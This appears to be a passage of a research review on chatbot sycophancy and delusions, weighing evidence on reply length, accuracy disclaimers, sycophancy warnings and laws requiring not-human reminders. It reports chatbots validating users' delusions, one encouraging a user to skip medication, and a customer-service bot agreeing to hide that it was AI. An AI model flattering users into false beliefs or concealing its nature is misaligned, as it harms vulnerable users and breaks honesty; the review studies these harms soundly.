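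The team did not separate length from content. The full history was longer than the partial one but also much more delusional, and the team did not test any model on 116 turns about an ordinary topic. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 suggest that content matters a great deal, because those models became more protective as signs of illness accumulated. Length therefore doesn't inevitably weaken a chatbot's safeguards. Most of the scores also come from a single reply to each of one invented user's messages. However, *DelusionEval* (2026), which uses real users' chats, also found more delusion-linked replies with longer histories.

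### Separating overload from sycophancy

Sycophancy determines which belief a chatbot supports, and overload could determine how strongly that support affects the reader. If sycophancy alone causes the harm, a two-line reply that endorses a delusion is as dangerous as a long one. If overload also matters, the long reply is more dangerous, but a long reply against a false belief should also work better than a short one. There is some evidence that AI can persuade people in both directions. Earlier studies cited by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that it could talk people into conspiracy theories and out of them. Overload can therefore hardly explain delusions unless the chatbot also agrees with the user in some way, though agreement alone might be enough.

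The evidence for sycophancy is also more direct. Several experiments have randomly varied how much a chatbot agreed with people and measured how certain they became. In Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, two short sequences of numbers were enough to produce the effect. Nobody has randomly varied length and measured how certain users became of a belief they already held. Records of real chats cannot show whether length has this effect, because a link between long conversations and firm delusions could arise from a tired reader, a chatbot that has adapted to the delusion, or an illness that makes the person write more.

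An experiment could vary length and agreement independently. Adults with no history of psychosis would bring an unproven idea of their own, such as a business plan or a theory, and rate their confidence in it. Half would talk to a chatbot that supported the idea and half to one that questioned it. Within each half, each person would receive replies of either 60 words with two checkable claims, 300 words with six, or 300 words with the same two claims padded out. Every reply would appear after the same delay, so speed could not explain the result. The replies would include a few planted errors, and one reply would have a caution two-thirds of the way down.

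If only agreement matters, the supportive chatbot will raise confidence by the same amount at every length. If people can't keep up with the number of claims, the six-claim version will have a larger effect and readers will catch a smaller share of its errors. If readers mistake elaborate wording for substance, the padded version will have a larger effect than the short one even though it adds no claims. Counting how many people remember the caution would test whether long text hides warnings. Suppose agreement raised confidence by 0.4 standard deviations with short replies and 0.6 with long ones. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 780 people in each of the six groups, or 4,700 in all.

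Morrin and colleagues propose supervised experiments to test the effect of months of use, which a single session would not test. The experiments would compare chatbot settings and track people's certainty, openness to contrary evidence and sleep afterwards. Reply length would be a fairly safe setting to start with, because researchers could shorten the replies existing users receive without exposing anyone to more flattery than they already get.

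## Whether accuracy disclaimers change what users believe

ChatGPT and Gemini show a short permanent line near the text box, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." A chatbot can also include a caution in the answer itself, for example that it is not a doctor, but chatbots have largely stopped giving that one.

### What users now see

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, sent 500 common medical questions, three times each, to language models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only when the model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

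The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the later ones are averages across several companies' models. But the rate also fell among OpenAI's models alone, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. The paper also reports that the rate for questions about medical images fell from 19.6% to 1.05%. The 1.05% looks wrong, because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers for between 26% and 69% of images, depending on the type, and the rates for the four 2025 models average about 10%.

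Sharma and colleagues deliberately did not count advice to see a doctor, which a chatbot may still give after it stops calling itself unqualified. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues included it in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026). In July 2025 they sent 227 real patients' questions about undiagnosed symptoms to four models, and 97% of the 908 answers advised seeing a professional. The difference in definition matters a lot for Grok 3, which gave no disclaimers in Sharma and colleagues' test but told the patient plainly or urgently to see a doctor in 89% of its answers to Reis and colleagues.

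Advice to see a doctor is arguably more useful than a statement about what the model is, because it tells people what to do. However, only 15 of the 227 questions were psychiatric, and someone who describes a new symptom already suspects that something is wrong, unlike a man who asks a chatbot to check his theory of physics.

### Whether people notice a disclaimer

People readily notice a label that appears once, before a conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 97.8% of participants who were shown a label identifying the chatbot as AI remembered it at the end of the survey. But 29.5% of those who were shown no label also reported seeing one. People may be so used to these labels that they assume one was there, so asking them afterwards doesn't reliably show whether they read it.

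In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated short paragraphs of advice about finance, medicine or AI. The disclaimer appeared in small type at the end, in bold at the end, in a banner at the top, or not at all. When people rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, bold type scored 3.40 out of 5, the banner 3.26 and small type 3.23. Placement made no statistically significant difference. Paragraphs with no disclaimer still scored 3.12, so the ratings evidently reflected something besides the disclaimer.

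Todkar also argues that disclaimers can backfire, because some people take them as a sign of honesty and trust the AI more. This is plausible, but the evidence is a handful of written comments. A proper test would compare trust in the same paragraphs with and without a disclaimer, and the paper reports no such comparison.

### What longer warnings do to trust

A longer warning can lower trust. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 500 American adults into five groups. One group saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" beneath five sample conversations about health. The other four first worked through a series of cards that each described a risk and gave an example of a bad answer. People who had read the cards trusted chatbots for health information less than those who had not, averaging 2.73 rather than 3.13 on a five-point scale (d = −0.45).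 Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. Explaining how language models produce errors made no clear further difference.

Among people who saw only the standard line, those who knew least about AI trusted it most. The cards lowered trust most among people who knew little about AI.

However, the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. In their written comments, many said they would verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. Some noticed, understood and believed the warnings but did not apply them to their own conversations. One participant wrote that "none of these are of large concern to me personally" and worried about other users instead.

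The cards also made almost no difference to people's preference for chatbots as company (d = −0.07). Companionship was the only one of five uses for which people consistently preferred a chatbot to a web search, whatever they had read. This is discouraging because several people in the reported cases treated the chatbot as a friend or partner. Zhou and colleagues gave every group a warning, so their experiment cannot measure the effect of the standard line by itself.

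In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images about ChatGPT on 592 Australian adults without a university education. Both made people less willing to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions without changing their willingness to ask lower-risk ones. A good warning should be selective in this way, but the trial measured what people intended to do, not what they did.

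### What people do with the advice

Lowering people's trust in AI does not necessarily protect them from a particular false statement. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) gave people a message designed to lower their trust in AI-generated information, then measured how much AI-written misinformation affected their reasoning. According to a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, the message lowered general trust but did not clearly reduce the misinformation's influence. Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophancy warning had a similar result.

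The most encouraging result on disclaimers predates ChatGPT. Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (2021), had 32 people ask four simulated voice assistants, similar to Siri or Alexa, about medication. All of the assistants gave advice that could have caused harm. Half of the answers ended with a spoken reminder that the information was no substitute for a doctor's advice. People said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 cases with the reminder and in 4 of the 64 without it.

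This reminder had advantages over a line under a text box because it came straight after the advice, people could hardly avoid hearing it, and it named a better source. It also practically gave participants the answer to the question that followed, and they could tell a researcher they would call a doctor without having to do it. Some participants said they would stop taking the reminder seriously if they heard it every time.

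The assistants also repeated each question back, either correctly or in garbled form. People said they would follow the harmful advice 33 times after a correct repetition and 21 times after a garbled one. People seem more likely to believe an assistant that shows it has understood the question, even though its answer may still be wrong. The chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs constantly showed such understanding by summarising what users had said.

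Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested whether ChatGPT's notice affected the diagnoses of 186 medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses for each of three deliberately ambiguous cases, then read an argument for the other diagnosis, which the researchers attributed to ChatGPT. Students who saw the notice changed 15.9% of their diagnoses, compared with 15.3% among those who didn't see it.

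The paper's title overstates its result. The students took so little of the advice that a warning could prevent little, and the margin of error is wide enough that the notice could have halved or doubled the odds of a change. The students are also very different from a person in a delusional spiral, who accepts most of what the chatbot writes.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested people who relied on ChatGPT much more. Thirty-six final-year school students in Estonia worked on eight maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, and half of the suggestions were wrong. Nineteen students had first spent about four minutes reading how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The other 17 had read only a brief introduction.

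| | Read the lesson | Read the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Correct suggestions rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, and a study this small would reliably detect only a very large effect. The difference in the second row was statistically significant. The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious of ChatGPT without making them better at telling its good advice from bad.

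*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) found a similar pattern in a larger experiment, which gave 400 people AI advice on logic questions and numerical estimates. According to Blanchard and colleagues, a permanent disclaimer made people rely less on wrong advice in at least some versions of the tasks, but it generally didn't help them to rely on the AI only when it was right. Direct instructions also had mixed results in *Interacting with fallible AI*, where telling people to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice improved their performance in only one of four experiments.

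More teaching may help, and *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that it improved how school students used a chatbot in a science task. But even long training doesn't fully protect people. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of instruction about AI. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors reasoned significantly worse than those who received sound suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

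### Cautions attached to a particular claim

Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Warnings about a particular claim or a known weakness looked more promising, although fewer studies have tested them.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises an experiment in which people were less likely to rely on wrong answers that contained a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depended on the exact wording. In another experiment, described in the review by Blanchard and colleagues, links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they made checking easier. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. In a further study, telling people where an AI system tended to fail helped them catch its errors in three kinds of task.

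These methods depend on identifying the doubtful claims, which is feasible for a drug dose or a court case but much harder for a user's belief that he has a mission. A chatbot that is agreeing with him may express no uncertainty, and any sources it cites may support some true detail rather than the belief built on it.

### A wrong fact and a delusion

Accuracy disclaimers are best suited to errors like the one that led to a poisoning doctors in Washington State described in 2025. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, which is toxic in such quantities, and used it for three months. He came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, then began to hallucinate, and spent three weeks there. The doctors never saw his chat, so nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT told him. He may have applied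 an answer about another use of bromide to his food.

Either way, he believed something false about a chemical before he became ill, and a pharmacist could have quickly corrected it. If a notice had persuaded him to ask one, it would have prevented both the poisoning and the psychosis that followed. Yet models were least likely to add a disclaimer to questions roughly like his. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions.

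Many delusions offer nothing comparable to check. A grieving woman cannot look up whether her brother left a digital copy of himself for her to find. The idea also often comes from the user, and a warning that the chatbot makes mistakes gives users no reason to doubt their own ideas. A man who already believes in his mission may even apply the warning only to replies that question the mission.

Failing insight is a further obstacle. The man whom Shah and Morrin treated did check ChatGPT's answers, but he did it by asking ChatGPT.

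Some of what chatbots write in these conversations is nonetheless ordinary misinformation, and some of it is dangerous. The 19-year-old whose chatbot encouraged him to skip doses could have asked a pharmacist about that advice, whatever else he believed. Allan Brooks's mathematics could also be checked, and an outside opinion ended his delusion. A notice telling users to ask a doctor or pharmacist before changing their medication might therefore prevent some harm even in people whose delusions it could not change, but nobody has tested such a notice on people with psychosis.

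### The case for keeping disclaimers

The best argument for accuracy disclaimers is that they are true. Chatbots make mistakes and are not doctors, and a fluent, confident answer can suggest otherwise. Disclaimers are also easy to add, and the experiments give some reason to think they help certain users, particularly those who know little about AI or who get a clear instruction at the right moment. A small benefit is worth having when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.

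The harm warnings do to users is probably also small, but not zero. The Estonian students rejected more good advice after their lesson, and some chatbot advice is very good. If chatbots almost always tell patients with a worrying symptom to see a doctor, a warning that made people ignore chatbots altogether would make them ignore that advice too.

Critics also object that a disclaimer makes the user responsible for the company's errors. One participant in Bickmore and colleagues' study, after hearing the spoken reminder, summed up its purpose as "Cover Yourself". Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) write in *Ask ChatGPT* that users "remain fully responsible for the final content" and should cross-check it. But Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies how people interact with AI, argues that if users have to judge the answers, "you basically free yourself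 of the obligation to provide the correct advice", as O'Donnell reports in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*. He also objects to companies dropping disclaimers, which he suspects makes people worry less and use the products more.

The objection is a good reason not to accept a disclaimer as a substitute for a safer product, but not a reason to remove one. A disclaimer also does not necessarily release a company from legal responsibility. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information appeared elsewhere on the site. Blanchard and colleagues take this and similar rulings as a sign that disclosure gives organisations only limited protection. They also point out that a company that posts a disclaimer usually advertises the same product, and that advertising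 it as reliable can undo the scepticism the disclaimer is meant to create.

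## Whether warnings about sycophancy reduce its influence

Unlike an accuracy disclaimer, a sycophancy warning gives users a reason to doubt ideas they brought to the chat themselves. But the banners that Ibrahim and colleagues tested lowered people's trust in the chatbot without clearly changing how they viewed their own conduct. Warnings have worked better against chatbots that argue with people about politics, and this contrast helps explain why sycophancy is hard to resist.

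### The banner experiment

Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 2,800 people through Prolific, a paid research platform, and included 2,610 in the analysis. Participants had to relate one of four kinds of dispute to their own lives, such as leaving somebody out or getting involved in someone else's business. They then discussed it for eight turns with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which was also instructed not to suggest an apology or any other step unless the person asked about it.

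One group saw no banner. The other three each saw a different banner above the chat throughout: the plain AI disclosure, the short sycophancy warning ("It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"), or the longer version, which also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being. Afterwards, people rated the chatbot, how far they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves.

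The table gives each group's difference from the group with no banner, in standard deviations. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Plain AI disclosure | Short sycophancy warning | Longer sycophancy warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | No clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
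| Perceived quality of replies | No clear change | No clear change | −0.14 |
| Willingness to return | No clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Belief in having been right | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
| Intent to make amends | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

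Even the largest of these effects is small. With a difference of 0.18, about 57% of the warned people would trust the chatbot less than the average unwarned person did, compared with 50% if the warning did nothing. The fall in moral trust is the most reliable result. Some of the others barely reach statistical significance, and the team made 18 comparisons of this kind, so one or two could be due to chance.

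### What the null result rules out

The team decided in advance that a banner would have no meaningful benefit if the confidence interval excluded improvements of 0.15 standard deviations or more. Improvement meant being less certain of having been right or having more intent to make amends. Only two of the six comparisons clearly meet that standard: those of the plain disclosure and the longer warning on intent to make amends. The plain disclosure's interval for belief in having been right ends at the threshold.

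The remaining three intervals are consistent with a small benefit, of at most 0.17 to 0.20. Ibrahim and colleagues accurately write that the warnings did not "reliably" reduce sycophancy's influence, but the data don't establish their further statement that warnings "do not reduce" it.

The value of a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations depends on how much influence there is to undo. In the similar experiment by Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy raised people's belief that they had been right by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to make amends by 0.49. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is fairly ordinary for such a scale, the longer warning's measured effect on people's belief that they had been right is about 0.14 points, or an eighth of the influence. Its best case, 0.2 standard deviations, is 0.3 points, or a little under a third.

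The banner experiment would therefore have detected a warning that undid half of sycophancy's effect on people's belief that they had been right. It could have missed an effect of that size only if the ratings had a standard deviation above 2.5 points, close to the maximum possible on a seven-point scale. The result for making amends is less decisive, because in the best case the short warning undid about 0.26 points of sycophancy's 0.49-point effect, just over half. These comparisons take the size of sycophancy's effect from another experiment, since everyone in the banner experiment talked to the sycophantic chatbot.

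Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar finding about political discussion. In Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that a sycophantic chatbot produced. This makes it less likely that the banners failed only because people are unusually stubborn about their own quarrels.

### Flattery that people see through

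People can recognise flattery and still respond to it. Marketing researchers Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta gave people a leaflet in which a department store praised their fashion sense, although the store obviously wanted their money and knew nothing about their clothes. According to the researchers' university, HKUST (2010), people who had only five seconds for each question rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably than people who could take their time.

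In another of their experiments, people chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store that had not flattered them. Of those who chose straight away, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back three days later. Chan and Sengupta conclude that people's favourable first reaction survives alongside the more sceptical opinion they form on reflection, and has more influence later. People may also forget why they were sceptical sooner than they forget the pleasant impression. The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* applies the finding to sales, advising sellers to flatter even customers they hardly know.

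The delay matters for chatbot warnings because Ibrahim and colleagues questioned people immediately after the chat, with the banner fresh in their minds. If chatbot flattery works like the leaflet's, a warning's small benefit could disappear within the week. However, Chan and Sengupta's participants had no warning, and the coupon they chose cost them nothing. They also saw through the leaflet's flattery because it was crude, and a chatbot's praise is harder to see through because it refers to what the user has just written.

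In one of the experiments, people who first wrote about a positive trait of their own were unaffected by the store's flattery. Perhaps praise has less influence on people who already feel good about themselves. If so, lonely or recently bereaved people might be more susceptible, but participants in these experiments were not chosen for being either.

### Warnings that worked against persuasion

The best evidence in favour of warnings comes from Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot that tried to change their opinions. In one study, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy, and in the other, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions. The chatbot argued against the person's view, or for a random side if the person was near the middle. Before the chat,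 some people read a warning that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, that they can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

Across both studies, the opinions of people who had read a warning moved 48% less than those of people who had not (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The size of the benefit depends on the averaging method, though. On a 100-point scale, unwarned people's opinions moved by 8.42 points on average, and warnings reduced this change by 2.06 points, or about a quarter. The two estimates probably differ because the methods give different weight to the two studies.

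In absolute terms, this reduction may be no larger than the effect of the sycophancy banners, which appeared to fail. If opinions have a standard deviation of about 25 points, a reduction of 2.06 points is 0.08 standard deviations, the same as the short banner's effect on people's belief that they had been right. Orchinik and Rand could detect such a small difference because they measured each person's opinion before and after the chat, which removes much of the variation between people. Ibrahim and colleagues measured only afterwards. But political persuasion was also weaker to begin with than the influence of sycophancy, so a reduction of that size removed a larger share of it.

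Warnings probably also help less when a chatbot agrees with the user than when it tries to change his mind. Someone warned about a persuasive chatbot can protect himself by keeping his original opinion, which most people are happy to do, but someone warned about a sycophantic chatbot has to doubt his own opinion. Dismissing the chatbot's agreement as worthless gives him no reason to change the view he brought to the conversation, even if that view is the problem, as it is for someone with the beginnings of a delusion.

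For the same reason, a warning can protect a false belief. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their political side made it less persuasive, even though it was arguing against a false belief. A user who has learned to distrust chatbots might likewise dismiss one that questions his delusion. Allan Brooks gave up his supposed mathematical discovery only because he took Gemini's assessment of it seriously.

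Agreeable chatbots can still give good advice. Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to AI improved people's decisions when there was a right answer. Orchinik and Rand saw no clear fall in warned people's trust in generative AI as a whole. That is a good sign, but they did not test whether these people also resisted sound arguments.

### Training people to ask differently

A warning might also help by teaching users, in a sentence, to put their views as questions instead of statements. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues report in *Ask don't tell* that models are less sycophantic when users do this.

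Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested training about sycophancy on 60 people with little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by their value in an imagined survival situation, first alone and then after discussing the ranking with GPT-4o. They did two such tasks, watched a video about AI and its sycophancy, and then did two more. For 32 of them, the training also covered ways to reduce sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of a request and asking for criticism and evidence. The other 28 learned general tips for writing clear requests.

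Compared with the general tips, the special training cut by about three quarters the odds that GPT-4o would give a wrongly chosen item the same rank as the person had (odds ratio 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). But wrong items appeared in the chatbot's advice as often as before, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that a model may repeat whatever is prominent in the conversation even when sycophancy is not the cause. Both groups watched the video about sycophancy, so the experiment can't show whether awareness alone helped.

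In a long conversation, asking better questions may achieve even less. Brooks repeatedly asked for an honest opinion, which is roughly what such training recommends, but by then the chat contained days of praise for his theory. Asking in a new conversation, or asking a person, would avoid that history.

### Why people distrust the chatbot but keep its verdict

Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations for their result, some much better supported than others. They suggest that sycophancy may work by making people feel understood, validated and cared for, while a warning only changes their considered judgment of the chatbot. The banners left these feelings unchanged, which fits this explanation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), an earlier paper by Ibrahim and others, also found that people chose sycophantic AI because it was easy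 and made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

This is the most promising explanation, but even if a warning leaves the feeling of being understood unchanged, that feeling may not be what convinces people they were right. Researchers could test this with two chatbots that both agree with the user, one warm and one curt. If feeling understood is what convinces people, the curt chatbot should convince them less, and a warning should reduce its influence more.

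People may also think that the warning applies to others, which psychologists call the third-person effect. One of Zhou and colleagues' participants showed this effect, but one result from Orchinik and Rand counts against this explanation. Some of their participants read an additional message saying that this chatbot had instructions to persuade *them*, and in which direction. The message worked no better than the general warning (p = 0.86), though the study could have missed a moderate difference.

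Users may accept that their chatbot could be sycophantic and still not notice when it is. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people solved problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, and often saw no difference between them, even though the less sycophantic one corrected more of their mistaken beliefs. A banner warning that the chatbot may wrongly agree with users leaves them to find the bad replies themselves, which these participants would have struggled to do.

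The remaining explanation has the least support. It holds that a warning gives people false confidence because they think they now understand the system. If this were true, warned users should rely on the chatbot more, but in the banner experiment they trusted it less. Any increase in people's belief that they had been right was also trivial, at most 0.03 based on the confidence intervals. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Puppart and Aru's study of Estonian students to support this explanation, but the lesson in that study seems to have made the students more suspicious of ChatGPT.

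A simpler possibility is that the warning leaves out the information people need to change their minds. A sycophantic chatbot talks less about the other person in a quarrel, so the user hears little of that person's side. A warned user may correctly conclude that the chatbot is biased and still not know what a fair adviser would have said. Chandra and colleagues simulated an ideal reasoner that correctly discounts what a sycophantic chatbot says, and even that reasoner needs some honest messages to find the truth.

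### Vulnerable users over months

The participants in the banner experiment were mostly adults aged 25 to 44, and each had one short conversation about a real but ordinary dispute. A person who is becoming psychotic would probably benefit less from a banner, because they may have stopped noticing it, lack the insight to apply it to themselves, or ask the chatbot about it and accept a reassuring answer.

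People who saw the warnings said they were less likely to return to the chatbot, which could matter more over months than it did in the experiment. If a warning led people to use chatbots less, it could reduce lost sleep and isolation even if it never changed a belief. But these people were only stating their intentions about a chatbot they had just started using. Someone who regards a chatbot as a friend or partner may be much less willing to leave it, as Zhou and colleagues' result on companionship suggests.

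### The trial that is missing

A longer trial could recruit adults who already use a chatbot heavily, so that nobody would receive more flattery than usual. At the start, each person would write down an idea, plan or grievance that they were discussing with the chatbot, and rate how sure they were of it. For three months, they would then use one of four versions:

- their usual chatbot with no sycophancy warning
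- the same chatbot with the short banner
- the same chatbot with a warning that appears only after it has repeatedly supported the same claim, and that suggests asking a particular friend or expert who has not seen the chat
- a less agreeable chatbot with no warning

Including the less agreeable chatbot would show how much the usual chatbot's agreeableness influences people, which the banner experiment could not. The timed warning would test whether people do better when they learn which of the chatbot's agreeing replies to doubt and where to check them. Each week, participants would again rate their certainty and report their sleep, and software would record when and how long they chatted. Interviewers who did not know which version each participant had used would ask whether the participant had discussed the idea with anyone else. Participants would give a final rating a month after the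 warnings stopped to show whether any benefit lasted.

Without adjusting for the starting ratings, the trial would need about 700 people in each group, the number that Ibrahim and colleagues recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.15. If the starting ratings correlated with the final ones at 0.7, adjusting for them would reduce this to about 360 in each group. To allow for a fifth of participants dropping out, the trial would then need to recruit about 1,800 people in all.

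Few of those 1,800 would be at risk of psychosis, so clinics for early psychosis would have to run a separate trial alongside normal treatment. With 300 patients, half of whom received the timed warning, the trial could detect a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations in how firmly patients held their beliefs, assuming the same correlation. Staff would see patients regularly and could withdraw anyone who was getting worse. The trial would be too small to show whether a warning prevents relapses, unless the effect is very large, so researchers would have to rely on changes in conviction, sleep and contact with other people.

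## Whether reminders that a chatbot is not human help or harm

New York, California and China require companies to remind at least some users of companion chatbots, which act as friends or partners, that they are not talking to a person. Supporters hope the reminders will keep people from becoming dependent on the chatbot. In February 2026, two researchers argued that the reminders could instead deepen lonely users' distress. The evidence on both sides is mostly indirect, and little of it concerns delusions.

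### What the laws require

New York's rule covers users of every age. The statute, published in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires a company to give the notice at the start of a conversation, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the conversation continues. Only the state attorney general can enforce it. The fines go to a suicide prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

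California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) requires repeated reminders only for users the company knows are minors. It requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Someone who opens ChatGPT knowing what it is, as most of the adults in the published cases did, would probably get no notice. A teenager who has lied about their age may not get one either.

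China's regulator published draft rules in December 2025. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the draft would have required a pop-up at first use, at each new login and whenever users showed signs of excessive use, and a prompt to take a break after two hours. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says companies must tell all users that they are dealing with AI, but it lists the pop-ups and two-hour reminders under the steps for users who show signs of dependence. The rules exclude services without continuing emotional interaction, such as work assistants, so they may not protect someone who asks a general chatbot to check their theory of physics.

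| | New York | California (SB 243) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 |
| Who gets repeated reminders | All users | Known minors | Users showing signs of dependence |
| Interval | At most three hours | At most three hours | Two hours of continuous use |
| Message | Not a human | Not a human; take a break | Content is AI-generated; length of use |
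| Penalty | Up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

New York's governor signed a further bill, S9051, on 28 October 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), it prohibits certain chatbot behaviour towards minors, including any suggestion that the chatbot is alive or feels human emotions. It leaves the existing reminders in place and adds no new ones. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), sees the law as part of a move by states beyond basic disclosures to regulating how chatbots are designed.

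A three-hour interval is long compared with ordinary use. California's legislators received one estimate that the average Character.AI user spends about two hours a day on the platform, too little to trigger a repeat reminder. The 13-year-old girl in London who stayed up for five hours at night would have received one repeat, after the third hour. Allan Brooks, at about 14 hours a day, could have received four a day in addition to the opening notice. New York's notification section does not specify whether a short pause restarts the three-hour count.

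### What legislators knew

California's legislators had much more material about harm than about reminders, on which they had very little. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis for an April 2025 hearing, presents the reminder as a way to counteract the problems it describes. These include compulsive use, a 17-year-old who withdrew from his family and began to injure himself, and the death of Sewell Setzer. It also quotes OpenAI's observation that some people testing GPT-4o had used language suggesting a bond with it, such as "This is our last day together."

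The July analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025), adds two cases in which a reminder would at least address the mistaken belief that a chatbot is human. In one, journalists got a customer-service bot to agree to hide from a patient that it was AI. In the other, a Belgian man who later killed himself believed that the chatbot Eliza was a real person. But none of the studies it cites tested whether reminders reduce attachment, let alone delusions.

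At that stage the bill would have required reminders for every user. Trade groups including TechNet objected that this was unnecessary for general-purpose chatbots, because people are much less likely to mistake them for humans. The committee's analysis replied that the bill was meant to protect users from the effects of intense relationships with chatbots, not from mistaking them for humans. That is a good reason to cover ChatGPT, where such relationships also occur. But reminders are a poor remedy, because they will not end the relationship if users already know that they are talking to software.

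Supporters of reminders can make a better argument from the Stanford chat logs, in which all 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient. People can also know that they are using a computer and still feel that they are talking to "someone", as *Beyond humanism* observes of companion chatbots. After several hours of affectionate conversation, a user may have stopped thinking about what the chatbot is, and a reminder might bring it back to mind. Legislators may reasonably act on this argument before anyone has tested it, especially if a reminder imposes almost no burden and does no harm.

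### The argument that reminders could backfire

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology at Michigan State University, doubt that reminders are harmless. They explain why in "Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky", an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. The paper reports no new experiment, although The Independent called it a "new study" in *One of the key ways that we protect people from AI*.

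The first argument against reminders is that attached users already know their chatbots aren't human. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* cites several studies of people in relationships with chatbots, who knew this and formed strong attachments anyway. This is good evidence that knowing doesn't always prevent attachment, but it can't show that knowing never does, because the studies would have missed people who lost interest once they thought about what the chatbot was. Such studies also don't compare people who received reminders with people who did not.

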